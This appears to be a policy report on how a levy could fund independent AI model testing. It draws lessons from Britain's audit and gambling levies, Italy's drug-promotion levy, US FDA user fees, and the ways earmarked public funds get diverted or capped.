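The Financial Reporting Council (FRC) oversees British auditors and also sets accounting standards and the corporate governance code. Professional bodies that supervise auditors are required to help fund audit regulation by the same law that gives them their role. The FRC also asks listed companies, large private companies and some public bodies for a levy based on their size, but they have no legal duty to pay it.

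Most companies pay the voluntary levy. Since 2004, ministers have had the power to impose a statutory levy for this kind of work. They have never used it, but it gives companies some reason to keep the voluntary one going. The arrangement let the government avoid an argument over a new charge, but the regulator had to stay on reasonable terms with the companies whose accounts it reviewed.

In January 2018 the construction company Carillion collapsed, months after publishing accounts that its auditor had approved. The government asked Sir John Kingman, a former Treasury official, to review the FRC. His *Independent Review of the Financial Reporting Council* (2018) called the FRC a "ramshackle house" and criticised its closeness to the firms it regulated, its weak powers and its reliance on voluntary funding. Kingman recommended replacing it with an Audit, Reporting and Governance Authority,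 answerable to Parliament and funded by a statutory levy. He also suggested that the new regulator might intervene in the choice of a company's auditor in limited circumstances, for example after finding problems with the company's audits.

The government accepted the case for a new authority and a compulsory levy, consulted on the details in 2021 and promised legislation in 2022. A new government promised a draft bill in 2024 but shelved it in January 2026. It said it still meant to give the FRC a firmer legal basis when Parliament had time. The new authority does not exist, and the FRC still asks companies for money they may refuse to pay.

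The United States had its compulsory fee within eight months of Enron's bankruptcy, because Congress put it in the same law as the regulator. Britain already had a regulator that could more or less cover its costs, so replacing the voluntary levy never became urgent, and each delay made the scandal easier to forget. Similarly, if a voluntary AI fund raised enough to keep a few evaluators in business, ministers could keep putting off the harder vote on making developers pay. Legislators who accept a voluntary fund as a first step could guard against this by writing the compulsory levy into the same law, with a date on which it takes effect unless they vote to stop it.

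## Replacing voluntary payments with a statutory levy: gambling in Britain

British gambling companies also spent years paying voluntarily for work on gambling harm, although the Gambling Act 2005 let ministers charge them for it. Ministers first used that power in 2025. The levy raised more than they had forecast, but some charities lost their old funding before they could get any of the new money.

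### What operators gave before 2025

The Gambling Commission, which licenses gambling operators in Great Britain, used to require each of them to contribute every year to research, prevention or treatment. It set no amount, so some operators complied by giving £1. Members of the Betting and Gaming Council, a trade association, gave £50 million in 2024. The law firm Harris Hagan remarked in its *White Paper Series* that the government's press release on the levy emphasised the £1 payments more than the £50 million.

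Much of the money went to GambleAware, a charity that commissioned services and studies from other organisations. It was the main funder of GamCare, which runs the national gambling helpline, according to Public Gaming's *GamCare says goodbye to GambleAware*. The Gambling Commission, rather than the donors, decided which studies GambleAware funded and set their research questions, according to the conflict-of-interest statement in *Assessing potential brief screening questions for use within different social care‐related contexts*, by Forward, Bramley and colleagues.

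Sam Chamberlain, a professor of psychiatry at the University of Southampton, told Medical Xpress (2022) that many researchers saw money linked to the industry as "compromised" even when a third party administered it, and that institutional rules stopped many universities and clinicians from accepting it. GambleAware could not continue without the industry's donations, regardless of who chose the studies it funded. In 2022 NHS England said it would stop taking GambleAware's money for its gambling clinics, because patients disliked using services that the industry paid for and clinicians saw a conflict of interest.

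The stigma probably kept people out of the field. In Times Higher Education's *Gambling research ‘at risk of going backwards’ despite new levy* (2025), John McAlaney, a psychologist at Bournemouth University, said that good colleagues would never go near gambling research because of the risk to their reputations. *Treatment of harmful gambling*, a review of British studies, found few of them. It noted an argument that the lack of a levy was partly to blame, but did not test this. *Gambling Disorder in the United Kingdom* proposed a 1 per cent levy, with the research money going to a body that did not depend on the industry for its existence, such as the Medical Research Council.

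### The base, the rates and the bill

*The Gambling Levy Regulations 2025* (2025) took effect on 6 April 2025. Most operators pay the levy on gross gambling yield, which is customers' stakes plus other income from the licensed activity, minus winnings. Lotteries run for good causes pay it on what they keep after prizes and donations.

| Type of operator | Rate | Levy on a base of £100 million |
|---|---|---|
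| Online betting, casinos and bingo; gambling software suppliers | 1.1% | £1.1 million |
| Betting shops and land-based casinos | 0.5% | £500,000 |
| Adult arcades, bingo halls and on-course bookmakers | 0.2% | £200,000 |
| Family arcades, pool betting, gaming machine suppliers and lotteries | 0.1% | £100,000 |

A company with both betting shops and a website pays a separate rate on each business. The National Lottery is exempt because it has its own legal framework, and nobody has to pay a bill of £10 or less.

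The levy charges some income twice. If an online casino with a yield of £100 million pays its software supplier £10 million, the casino owes £1.1 million on the full yield and the supplier owes another £110,000 on the £10 million. An AI levy on both developers and the businesses that build products on their models would also charge some income twice, unless the law let those businesses deduct what they paid the developer.

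The government wanted the levy to raise £90 million to £100 million a year. It first proposed rates of 1 per cent for online operators and 0.4 per cent for betting shops, with no charge below a yield of £500,000. Racing Post's *Independent bookmakers face 'hammer blow' from new statutory levy on gambling operators* reported that ministers raised both rates because the original plan would have brought in only £84 million. The regulations also dropped the £500,000 threshold, so a bookmaker with a yield of £400,000, which would have owed nothing under the proposal, now owes £2,000.

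The Gambling Commission invoices operators on 1 September, using figures they already report to it, and they must pay in full before 1 October. If an operator doesn't pay, the commission must revoke its licence unless it thinks an administrative error caused the failure. If an operator corrects its figures after getting the invoice, the commission adjusts the next year's bill. For most licences, the first bill used nine months of returns, increased by a third to represent a full year.

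The commission's one large mistake was billing operators in September 2025 for revenue from customers abroad as well as in Great Britain. It later decided that the regulations covered only customers physically in Great Britain when they gambled, so it cancelled the charges on foreign revenue and promised refunds by the end of February 2026, according to the Gambling Commission's *Statutory Gambling Levy* (2025).

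### More money than expected

In a December 2025 statement reproduced by Parallel Parliament (2025), ministers announced that the levy had raised just under £120 million (about $160 million), "subject to final checks". This is more than the illustrative AI fund would need. The research share, a fifth of the total, later came to £22.1 million, which implies a total of about £110 million. The refunds may explain the difference. Both totals are above the forecast.

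The amount will probably keep changing, because the regulations fix the rates and not the budget. Tupikova (2026), in *UK Gambling Yield Hit a Record £17.5bn*, reported that online casino yield grew by 14.8 per cent in 2025–26, to £5.7 billion. At 1.1 per cent, that growth would add about £8 million to the 2026 bills, though a fall in online betting would offset some of it. More gambling may well cause more harm that needs treatment, so the case for letting this fund grow with its industry is stronger than it would be for an AI testing fund.

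Ministers also fixed how to divide the money. Half goes to treatment, through NHS England and the Scottish and Welsh governments. Thirty per cent goes to prevention, which the Office for Health Improvement and Disparities (OHID) leads in England. The remaining 20 per cent goes to research, mostly through UK Research and Innovation (UKRI), the national research funding agency. The Gambling Commission gets a small part of the research money (£2.8 million in 2026–27) for its own studies.

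Fixed shares stop one commissioner from taking another's money, but they don't adjust to how much each can use. UKRI would still get its 20 per cent even if research groups were short of staff while treatment clinics had waiting lists.

### How UKRI has spent the research share

In May 2026 UKRI announced its largest awards so far. Its announcement, *UK's largest independent gambling harms research centre launches*, lists a new Evidence Centre led by four universities, along with 19 research partnerships, 32 rapid reviews of existing evidence and four policy fellows. UKRI had planned an initial £10 million for the centre and up to £50,000 for each review.

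The partnerships are a cautious way to build up a small field. The University of St Andrews' *Funding awarded for new national research programme on gambling harms* describes a one-year award of £150,000, during which the team will prepare a bid for a four-year project worth £5 million. If all 19 partnerships got the same amount, UKRI would spend less than £3 million to find out which teams deserve the larger grants. An AI fund could try out new evaluators in the same way before trusting them with a frontier model.

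UKRI's usual terms would suit AI evaluators less well than universities. A notice reproduced in Startup Networks' *Gambling harms research grants* offered to pay 80 per cent of the cost of projects worth up to £2 million. A university can cover the remaining 20 per cent, up to £400,000, from its own funds, but a small evaluator might have to ask a developer for it.

Some of the levy's recipients also have an interest in the results of the work it funds. The charity Gambling with Lives is a partner in a project to develop and evaluate its own education programme, Chapter One, according to London South Bank University's *New funding for gambling harm programme built on lived experience and evidence* (2026). Chapter One is also due to receive £3.06 million from the prevention share. The university's involvement gives some protection against bias, but the charity would clearly prefer a favourable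 result, even though no gambling company is paying for the evaluation directly.

It is too early to know whether levy-funded studies reach different conclusions from those GambleAware paid for. Most of the new projects began in 2026.

### The gap between the old money and the new

GambleAware's income fell from £86.5 million in 2023–24 to £29.7 million in 2024–25, the year before the levy began. SBC News (2026) attributed the fall to a drop in both voluntary contributions and the regulatory settlements that operators pay after breaking the rules. Operators had known since the 2023 white paper that a compulsory charge was likely, and voluntary donations would not reduce it.

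GambleAware had campaigned for a levy for years and had hoped to keep commissioning services with the money, but ministers gave that role to public bodies. In July 2025 the trustees decided to close the charity by 31 March 2026, and its *Trustees' Annual Report* acknowledged a risk of disruption to services.

The new commissioners had the money months before they had a way to distribute it. Operators paid by October 2025. In a December debate, an MP said there were "genuine questions" about who would get the money (Parallel Parliament, 2025). OHID accepted applications for prevention grants for just over three weeks in January and February 2026. It published its first list of awards in early April, about a week after GambleAware closed.

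Some established organisations were not on the list. OHID refused to fund Gamban, which makes software that blocks gambling websites, because it was a limited company (SBC News, 2026). A free service that combined the software with self-exclusion and confidential support closed, and Gamban began charging users in England and Scotland. The decision left people paying for about seven months for a service that had been free. OHID reversed it in November, when it added Gamban and six other organisations (Tupikova, 2026, *OHID Adds Gambling with Lives and Gamban to Levy Prevention Fund*). Gamban's provisional award is £2.71 million over two years, out of £39.7 million for 40 organisations (Evans, 2026, *OHID expands gambling-harm funding to £39.7 million across 40 organisations*).

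The Department for Culture, Media and Sport (DCMS) set up the *Gambling Levy Transition Fund* to offer three months' funding, from 1 April 2026, to charities that had relied on the voluntary system and failed to win levy grants. They could apply until the end of April and backdate their claims. A network of people with experience of gambling harm complained that some charities faced difficult choices about whether to continue, according to Focus Gaming News' *Grants launched to help UK charities*.

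Larger charities could wait more easily. GamCare entered the new system with £16 million in reserves, according to SBC News' *GamCare banks £16m buffer to protect frontline services under levy transition* (2026), and won the largest prevention grant, just over £4 million. In Wales, the first projects under a levy grant scheme for voluntary organisations are due to start on 7 December 2026, according to WCVA's *Gambling Harms*. That is 20 months after the levy took effect and more than eight months after GambleAware closed.

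### Researchers with past industry money

In June 2025 UKRI invited bids to run its new research centre. It made partnerships with organisations outside universities "essential" and listed "industry" as one kind of partner. Critics told the British Medical Journal that UKRI's policies would not protect research from the gambling industry's influence, according to Focus Gaming News' *Researchers claim studies funded by new UK gambling levy could have conflict*. UKRI replied that by "industry" it had meant businesses of any kind. It revised the call for bids seven times in under two months.

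UKRI's rules now bar companies that pay the levy from receiving research grants. UKRI also does not expect researchers to hold money from those companies while they hold a levy grant. It allows contact with gambling companies only for a limited time and a specific purpose, and only when the research could not be done well without it.

The remaining argument is about money that researchers took in the past. Rebecca Cassidy, an anthropologist at Goldsmiths, University of London, told Times Higher Education that five years is a good standard delay for researchers who have taken industry money. Other academics wanted at least three years and would have counted GambleAware grants as industry money. McAlaney replied that this would exclude nearly every established gambling researcher. Heather Wardle, who leads the new Evidence Centre, is one of several who declared past GambleAware funding in the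 statement by Forward and colleagues. UKRI chose to review conflicts of interest case by case.

UKRI's choice to review conflicts case by case seems right for a small field, provided that it publishes the conflicts it finds. A long ban would have excluded most of the people who knew how to do the work, including some who took GambleAware's money only because there was little other funding. But case-by-case review relies on UKRI's judgement, and its clumsy first call gave critics a reason to doubt that judgement.

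A five-year ban would do even more damage in AI, where few qualified evaluators have no past ties to developers. A new fund could instead bar evaluators from taking developers' money once they join, and from work involving any developer that had recently employed them.

### Ministers in place of the industry

The levy also gave ministers more influence. The Gambling Commission collects it under the government's "strategic direction", and a Levy Programme Board of members from government departments and the Scottish and Welsh administrations oversees the spending. The board's main duty is to make sure the commissioners deliver the government's objectives, according to SBC News (2025).

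Vixio's *GambleAware's Demise Stokes Fears Over Future Of UK Research, Treatment* reported concern that research would become politicised. Ministers answer that UKRI, OHID and the NHS decide what to fund within their shares. Focus Gaming News' *UK gambling minister says levy board will prevent conflicts of interest* reported that when Chamberlain raised conflicts of interest at a conference, the gambling minister, Baroness Twycross, said the board would prevent them. A board of officials can limit gambling companies' influence, but it is poorly placed to protect a study that embarrasses the government. DCMS makes gambling policy and the Treasury collects gambling taxes, so both could have reasons to dislike certain findings. UKRI's independent peer review protects such studies better, because ministers don't pick the projects.

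### Moving an AI fund from voluntary to compulsory

A voluntary AI fund could face the same fall in donations once developers expected a levy. A legislature could prevent this by letting developers subtract gifts made in the last voluntary year from their first compulsory bill. A developer that expected to owe $30 million could then give $10 million early and pay $20 million later. It would pay the same total either way, but the evaluators would get a third of the money a year sooner.

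The new administrator should also take over existing contracts for a year before asking evaluators to compete for new ones. Few evaluators are likely to have reserves like GamCare's, and an engineer who left for a developer during a three-month gap might not return. The rules on who can receive money should be final before the old fund closes, because some AI evaluators are companies and could be caught out as Gamban was.

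The gambling levy's collection system would be much harder to copy. Thousands of operators hold gambling licences, so the commission can revoke one for non-payment without much effect on the market or the levy's income. Frontier developers have no comparable licence. If a government created one and then revoked it over an unpaid bill, it would cut its citizens off from a leading model and could lose a large part of the fund's income. Developers would know this, so they would take the threat of revocation less seriously.

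The commission also learns from regular returns what each operator earned from customers in Great Britain. An AI developer may know only that a company in London bought access to its model, and not where the people or automated agents using it were. A British AI levy would probably have to use the buyer's billing address, which is easier to check than users' locations, though buyers could also change it more easily.

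UKRI can keep researchers almost entirely apart from gambling companies because many studies of gambling harm need only patients, surveys or public records. Evaluators of unreleased AI models, however, need the developer's help. An AI fund could copy UKRI's ban on industry money, but it would also need rules for the daily contact between evaluators and the developers whose models they test.

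## Paying for independent studies with a levy: drug companies in Italy and the United States

Since 2004, drug companies in Italy have paid the country's drug regulator a levy that partly funds clinical studies they would have little reason to run themselves. American drug companies have paid fees to their regulator, the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), since 1992 to speed up its review of their applications to sell new drugs.

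### A charge on promotion

Gazzetta Ufficiale's *Legge 24 novembre 2003, n. 326* (2003) created both the Italian Medicines Agency (AIFA) and the levy. Each company must declare by 30 April what it spent on promotion in the previous year. It then pays 5 per cent of what remains after subtracting the cost of its promotional staff.

Half the money buys drugs for patients with rare diseases and, for patients with serious illnesses, promising drugs that are not yet on the market. The other half pays for independent information about drugs, safety monitoring and research, including trials that compare one drug with another. The law does not set how much of that half goes to research.

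According to AIFA's *Autocertificazione e relativo contributo ex art. 48, commi 17 e 18* (2026), a 2021 law on rare diseases added another 2 per cent. A company that spent €100 million on promotion, including €60 million on staff, would now owe 7 per cent of the other €40 million, or €2.8 million. Moving €10 million from advertising to sales representatives would reduce its levy by €700,000. AIFA relies on the companies' own figures, but warns them that false declarations can be a crime and that it may ask other authorities to check.

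*Complaints, Complainants, and Rulings Regarding Drug Promotion*, a study of Britain and Sweden, called the Italian levy an attractive way to counterbalance the industry's influence. Companies that spend more on advertising to doctors pay more for independent evidence. The drawback is that research income depends on the companies' marketing budgets rather than on how many drugs need studying.

### From a topic to an award

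A €20 million call for proposals, approved in March 2025, shows how AIFA distributes the research money. The steps come from AIFA's (2025) rules for applicants.

1. **Topic.** AIFA's board chose two topics, resistance to antibiotics and similar drugs, and precision medicine, which matches treatment to a patient's genes and circumstances.
2. **Application.** Researchers wrote their own questions within 13 broad lines of enquiry. They could ask for up to €1 million for a trial lasting up to three years.
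3. **Screening.** AIFA's research office checks that each proposal is eligible. The institutions involved may not own the licence for the drug under test or share financial interests with the company that does, although a company may help pay for the drug itself.
4. **Scoring.** A panel gives each proposal 1 to 9 points for originality, scientific quality, feasibility, value to the health service and the researchers' record. A proposal needs 25 points out of 45 to qualify.
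5. **Award.** The board approves the ranking, AIFA publishes it, and the winners sign contracts. Any money left over goes to later calls.

Researchers had submitted 107 proposals by the November deadline, according to AIFA (2025). If every winner asked for the maximum, the money would pay for 20 of them.

AIFA appointed the panel on 28 July 2026, eight months after the deadline and almost 17 months after the board had approved the call (AIFA, 2026). Twelve of the 19 members worked for AIFA, and none received a fee. This is closer to an internal assessment than to ordinary peer review. The arrangement keeps companies out, but AIFA also negotiates drug prices with their makers, so it could have reason to avoid a study showing it had agreed to pay too much.

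A separate call on rare diseases had attracted 100 proposals by July 2025 (AIFA, 2025). In June 2026, AIFA announced 19 awards worth €17.6 million, funded under the 2021 law (AIFA, 2026).

### Results that companies had little reason to look for

The programme started large and soon shrank, as figures in Rasi, in *A cinque anni dal decreto sugli studi non profit*, show.

| Call | Projects funded | Money |
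|---|---|---|
| 2005 | 54 | €35 million |
| 2006 | 51 | €29 million |
| 2007 | 46 | €13 million |
| 2008 | 38 | €13 million |

One more call brought the total to 207 projects and almost €100 million. By 2018, AIFA had supported 282 studies through nine calls, according to *Rare disease clinical trials in Italy (2022–May 2026)* (De Paola, Galliccia and colleagues, 2026).

The best evidence on results comes from *Italian program for independent research on drugs* (Traversa, Masiero and colleagues, 2016). They found published results for 39 (63 per cent) of 62 rare-disease projects from the first three calls. The median time from contract to publication was 74 months. For comparison, they cite a study of 894 trials in Switzerland, Germany and Canada, of which 59 per cent had led to a full publication after a median of more than 11 years.

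Several of the projects asked questions that a drug company would normally leave alone.

- **A cheaper product.** A trial of 251 patients with severe haemophilia compared two forms of a clotting protein, factor VIII. Patients on the more expensive synthetic form were more likely to develop antibodies that stopped the treatment working. Traversa and colleagues calculated that switching to the form made from donated plasma could save Italy's health service more in a year than the rare-disease projects had cost altogether.
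- **A smaller dose.** Another study tested a low dose of the drug rituximab for a blood-vessel disease linked to hepatitis C. AIFA then made that dose available through the health service. The drug's maker had little to gain from showing that patients could manage with less of it.
- **A treatment target.** A trial of 365 people with a disease that thickens the blood compared a strict target for their red-cell level with a looser one. Cardiovascular deaths and major clots were almost four times as frequent under the looser target.

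Makers of the plasma product might have welcomed the haemophilia result, so industry might eventually have paid for that trial. The other two questions had no obvious commercial sponsor. In the 2008 call, AIFA gave €420,000 for another trial with no obvious commercial sponsor, which compared two long-established drugs for high blood pressure in pregnancy.

#### Projects that stopped

GIMBE, an Italian foundation that promotes evidence-based medicine, followed up all 207 early projects with AIFA's cooperation. Tognaccini (2016), in *La ricerca indipendente?*, reported that 124 had finished, 44 had stopped early, 36 were still running and three had never begun. Projects started an average of 515 days after AIFA approved the grant. Only a quarter appeared in public trial registers.

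The projects that stopped early had received €9.6 million. The largest share, €3.4 million, had gone to projects that failed to recruit enough patients. Another €1.3 million had gone to projects whose researchers couldn't get the drug or the placebo, and about €500,000 to projects whose research question had become obsolete. A further €4.7 million had gone to finished projects with no publications yet.

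GIMBE called the money spent on stopped projects wasted, and some researchers objected angrily. Traversa and colleagues replied that AIFA released money only as projects reached agreed milestones, and that institutions had to return uncommitted funds. Traversa had helped run the programme, so he was partly defending his own work. Both sides can be right about the facts, because milestone payments limit the loss when a study fails but don't guarantee a result. AIFA later tightened its contracts and made the last payment depend on publication.

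#### Years without a call

Addis (2012) wrote that AIFA had in effect stopped funding independent research from 2009. AIFA launched a call in 2012 but did not publish the ranking until March 2016. An AIFA official told Tognaccini that the research budget was tied to companies' promotional spending and fell with it. This explains smaller calls but not the lack of them. According to GIMBE (2015), about €38 million set aside for research between 2010 and 2015 had never been used.

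Traversa and colleagues blamed scepticism about independent research, and suspected that the lack of quick results had discouraged officials. That suspicion is plausible, since hardly any of the studies could have reported within the first three years.

In AIFA's *Conferenza Nazionale GIMBE 2016* (2016), the agency's president promised a call every year. AIFA held calls in 2016, 2017 and 2018, then none until 2023. By May 2026, AIFA (2026) was describing its calls as periodic but impossible to schedule.

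The money also leaves the agency slowly. Research grants cost AIFA €3.5 million in 2022 and €4.6 million in 2023, according to its *Costi contabilizzati 2023* (2024), and €6.4 million in 2024 and €3.9 million in 2025, according to its *Costi contabilizzati 2025* (2026). The four-year total of €18.4 million is less than the €20 million in the 2025 call alone. Some delay is normal when researchers are paid by milestone, but companies must pay by 30 April every year, and AIFA has no similar deadline for spending the money.

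The levy has not made independent trials common either. De Paola and colleagues, who work at AIFA, found that non-commercial studies made up a small and shrinking share of Italian rare-disease trials between 2022 and May 2026.

### America's fees for faster reviews

The Prescription Drug User Fee Act of 1992 lets the FDA charge companies that apply to sell a new drug. An application with clinical data cost about $4.3 million in the 2025 fiscal year, and companies also pay yearly fees for drugs already on sale. The FDA keeps the application fee even if it refuses approval. Companies had resisted such fees for years but accepted these because the FDA promised to hire more reviewers and meet deadlines.

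The law must be renewed every five years. Before each renewal, FDA officials negotiate the fees and performance goals with the industry's trade associations. They consult patient and consumer groups separately, then send the agreed package to Congress. Congress can change the package, but legislators are under pressure to pass it on time because the FDA would have to start dismissing reviewers if the fees lapsed. The current version expires in September 2027.

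The main goal is for the FDA to act on 90 per cent of standard applications within ten months and 90 per cent of priority applications within six. For entirely new drugs, these periods start after a 60-day check that the application is complete. The FDA can meet a deadline by turning the drug down or by telling the company what evidence is missing.

Reviews did become faster. *Analysis of US Food and Drug Administration new drug and biologic approvals* found that the average number of approvals using priority review more than doubled after 1992. Other laws encouraged quick approval in the same period, so the change can't be attributed to the fees alone.

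#### Decisions just before the deadline

According to the review *Factors influencing FDA drug approval decisions beyond clinical trial evidence*, Carpenter and colleagues found that after 1992 approvals bunched just before the deadlines, and that this bunching was associated with more safety problems once drugs were on sale. One possible explanation is that reviewers who ran short of time approved drugs while they still had doubts.

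After an early version of this research was published in 2008, FDA staff said its data contained errors. Carpenter's team corrected the data and still found a link, and a fuller study in 2012 reached a similar conclusion.

The link may still have another cause. Difficult applications probably take longest to decide, so they would be decided near the deadline and lead to more problems later even if nobody had hurried. A later safety problem also doesn't prove that the FDA made a mistake. *When Public Health Goes Wrong* discusses Carpenter and Ting's 2005 argument that some side effects could not have been detected before approval. Delay also harms patients who are waiting for drugs that work.

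The evidence also does not show that the fees made the FDA generally lenient. The same review of approval decisions found that when the FDA disagreed with its expert committees, it was usually more cautious than they were. The research on deadlines gives good reason to worry about rushed decisions, but it is much weaker evidence that companies bought favourable ones.

The fees affected which work the FDA did. Until 2002 it could spend them only on reviewing drugs before approval, not on monitoring approved drugs for harm. Congress relaxed this restriction that year and removed it in 2007. The talks held every five years have also expanded beyond speed to cover some of the kinds of evidence the FDA will consider.

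### Who should choose the questions in AI

Italy's levy on drug companies funds studies of questions the companies did not ask, whereas the American fee pays for faster review of a company's own application. Proposals for AI testing range between these two arrangements.

| AI design | Closer precedent | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Each developer pays for its own model's test | American fee | The developer wants an answer so that it can release the model |
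| Hassabis's standards body | American fee | Developers submit models and wait for the result |
| Thomas's regulator | Between the two | Computing providers pay, but developers elect some of the board |
| The fund proposed by Kalkar and colleagues | Mostly the Italian levy | Companies pay but have no part in governing the fund |

The last design mostly follows the Italian scheme, except that the fund would test the payers' own products. A developer might happily pay for a quick check that its model can be released, but would be less keen to fund a study of whether its safeguards still work after six months of attacks by users. Both matter, but if developers could negotiate the fund's agenda, it would probably pay for many release checks and few long-term studies.

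Developers can fairly negotiate over speed, including how many evaluators are available and when the time limit starts, but they should not negotiate over which dangers get tested. Once the statute names the dangers, a public body could turn them into topics each year. Evaluators could then propose specific questions, as Italian researchers do. Developers could still comment publicly on whether a test was technically sound.

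An evaluator should be able to report that it lacks enough evidence when a legal deadline arrives, as the FDA can. The fund could also record how close to the deadline each evaluation finished and back-check more of the last-minute ones. If those were less reliable, the fund would find out sooner than the FDA's critics did.

Work with a deadline tends to push aside work without one, so the fund should give longer studies their own staff. Those studies would need to start sooner than the Italian ones did, because a project that began 515 days after its grant would often examine a model the developer had already replaced. Evaluators on standing contracts could begin within days, and the fund could reserve competitive calls for questions that outlast any one model, such as whether a hacking test predicts what criminals can do with a model in practice.

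## Keeping the money for its purpose

Italian drug companies kept paying their levy in years when the regulator held no calls for research. Earmarked money can also be lost before it reaches the people who are supposed to spend it. Ring-fencing rules are meant to prevent this, but they often stop one kind of loss and still allow another.

### Capping what an agency may spend

The US Patent and Trademark Office has been funded entirely by user fees since the early 1990s, but it can spend them only up to a limit that Congress sets each year. The Congressional Research Service's *U.S. Patent and Trademark Office Appropriations Process* (2017) explains that the committee setting the limit had a reason to keep it low. The committee had to keep its total spending under a cap, and the fees the office collected were subtracted from that total. If the office collected $1.2 billion and could spend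 only $1.1 billion, the committee had another $100 million for unrelated programmes.

One estimate puts the fees withheld from the office between 1990 and 2004 at $680 million. An association of patent owners, which had an interest in the dispute, puts them at $747.8 million. For the next five years the office could spend all its fees, but by the association's figures it lost the use of another $260.7 million in 2010 and 2011. Defenders of the spending limits said the office still had enough to operate.

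A 2011 law created a reserve fund for fees the patent office collects above the limit. Only the office can use the money, but Congress still has to approve its release, so the office no longer loses the money but may have to wait for it. In the USPTO's *Budget Estimates, FY 2026*, the office expected to get $369 million back from the fund.

### Moving the money to other uses

American telephone customers pay small charges towards the 911 emergency call system. These charges raised $4.03 billion in 2023, and the FCC's *Sixteenth Annual Report to Congress* (2024) found that three states had diverted at least $215.7 million of that money.

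New Jersey put its $131.2 million into an account with "Trust Fund" in its name. It spent $24.7 million on emergency calls and, as state law allowed, the other 81 per cent on programmes such as the state police and support for the National Guard. New York's law sends 41.7 per cent of its main surcharge to the state's general fund, a share that came to $109.2 million. Nevada lets counties spend such money on body cameras for police officers, and nobody knows exactly how much they spent on them.

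New Jersey argued that its fee had always had several purposes. The FCC accepts such fees if the law fixes the share for emergency calls and the state keeps that share separate, but New Jersey did neither. The British gambling levy would come closer to meeting that test because it has fixed shares for treatment, prevention and research.

| Year | States and territories diverting | Amount | Share of all charges |
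|---|---|---|---|
| 2017 | 7 | $285.0 million | 9.7% |
| 2020 | 5 | $207.8 million | 6.5% |
| 2023 | 3 | $215.7 million | 5.35% |

The first row comes from an earlier FCC report and the second from the FCC's *13th Annual 911 Fee Report* (2021). Federal rules listing acceptable uses took effect in October 2021. Two states have since dropped off the list of those diverting fees, but the amount diverted was slightly higher in 2023 than in 2020 because New York and New Jersey kept doing it. Publicity hasn't stopped New York or New Jersey either. The FCC has named New York in its reports since 2009, and in 2019 one of its commissioners wrote to the governors of New York, New Jersey and Rhode Island asking them to stop, according to the Empire Center's *The 411 on New York's 911 Skim*. Of the three states, only Rhode Island was off the list by 2023.

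### Keeping what is left over

Large British employers have paid an apprenticeship levy of 0.5 per cent of their pay bills since 2017. The Treasury sets England's apprenticeship budget at each spending review, separately from the levy's receipts, and takes back whatever the department fails to spend, according to HM Treasury's *Apprentices* (2025). Apprenticeships can therefore lose money when the budget is set below what the levy raises, and again when the department underspends.

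In the early years most of the loss came from unspent budgets. FE Week's *DfE forced to finally reveal true amount of apprenticeship funding* (2022) reported that the department had returned more than £2 billion between 2017 and 2021, or 23 per cent of a budget that was officially ring-fenced. In 2023–24 the department returned only £16 million, according to FE Week's *DfE's revised 2023-24 apprenticeship budget was 99% spent*.

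The larger loss is now the gap between the levy's receipts and the budget. Receipts reached £4.1 billion in 2024–25 (HM Treasury's *Apprenticeship Levy* (2026)). FE Week's *DfE raids budgets to cover landmark apprenticeships overspend* estimated receipts of £4.2 billion for the following year. Of that, England's budget would take £3.075 billion and the devolved governments about £500 million, leaving the Treasury with roughly £623 million. FE Week later projected that the Treasury would keep £1.14 billion in 2028–29, almost a quarter of that year's receipts.

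IPPR's *Over £3 billion in unspent apprenticeship levy lost to Treasury ‘black hole’* gives a third figure that often appears in this debate, the £3.3 billion that employers failed to use within the time limit over three years. That money was in employers' own allowances, which are separate from the department's budget, so adding it to the other losses would be a mistake.

The Treasury can keep so much because the rate is fixed while ministers choose the budget separately. If the rate of an AI levy were calculated from its budget, much less would be left over.

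### Automatic cuts

A 2011 American law required across-the-board spending cuts, known as sequestration, if Congress failed to reduce the deficit by $1.2 trillion. When the cuts began in 2013, the PCAOB, the audit regulator, asked the Justice Department whether they applied to its fees. It had a respectable argument that they did not, because it takes no money from the Treasury and the law that created it says its receipts are not "public monies of the United States".

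The Department of Justice's *Sequestration of Public Company Accounting Oversight Board Funds* (2013) concluded that the cuts did apply to the board. The law covered every account in the president's budget except those Congress had exempted by name. The board had been in the budget since its creation, and Congress had not exempted it. The law also exempts activities paid for by "voluntary payments", but the White House budget office decided that patent fees did not qualify, so they were cut too. A compulsory levy would have an even weaker claim to that exemption.

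The PCAOB gets the withheld money back a year later. The $22.8 million it withheld in 2025 became available in 2026, when it had to withhold another $20.6 million, or 5.7 per cent of its budget. The SEC used the $2.2 million difference to reduce the fee companies paid. The cut therefore has the largest effect in its first year, because after that the money released from the previous year roughly covers each new cut. For the illustrative $100 million fund, a first cut of 5.7 per cent would be $5.7 million, which is the cost of almost two evaluations. One sentence in the statute naming the fund as exempt would prevent the cut.

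### Crowding out

A fund can spend every dollar correctly and still add less than it seems to, because the government may cut what it was already spending on the same purpose. Economists call this crowding out. Many American states earmark lottery profits for schools, and researchers have tried to measure how much this raises school spending.

Thomas Garrett's 2001 study of Ohio found no sign that lottery money had increased school spending. Later comparisons of many states, by Neva Novarro in 2005 and by William Evans and Ping Zhang in 2007, did find an increase, of very roughly 50 to 80 cents for each lottery dollar earmarked for schools. The rest had in effect replaced other state money. States that adopt lotteries may differ from those that don't, so these estimates are less certain than experimental results would be.

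Crowding out is limited in AI testing because a government can withdraw only the money it already spends. States spend far more on schools than their lotteries raise, so a legislature could offset every lottery dollar. But a government that spends $20 million a year on testing and introduces a $100 million levy could cut at most $20 million, leaving at least $80 million of new money. The risk is greater in Britain because the AI Security Institute already has a substantial public budget. Ministers could also hold back increases they would otherwise have made, and philanthropists could give their money to something else.

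Some replacement may be deliberate, since one reason for a levy is to make developers pay instead of taxpayers. If legislators want the levy to increase testing, they can require the government to maintain its own spending. For example, the levy might fall by one dollar for every dollar that public spending on testing drops below $20 million, adjusted for inflation. Cutting the institute's budget would then save the Treasury money but visibly shrink total funding for testing, and developers would not make up the difference.

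### Which protections work

| Protection | What it blocks | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Collection outside the treasury | The treasury keeping part of the receipts | Automatic cuts |
| Permanent authority to spend | Yearly spending caps | Automatic cuts |
| A trust with independent trustees | Transfers by ministers or officials | Transfers under a new law |
| A statutory list of permitted uses | Spending on other programmes | Delays, caps and crowding out |
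| A reserve with release rules | Loss of unspent money at the end of the year | A new law taking the reserve |
| Independent audit | Hidden transfers and underpayment | Transfers made openly |
| Refunds of surplus | Retention of unspent money | A bad year with no cushion |
| A minimum for existing public spending | Crowding out | Slower growth in public spending |

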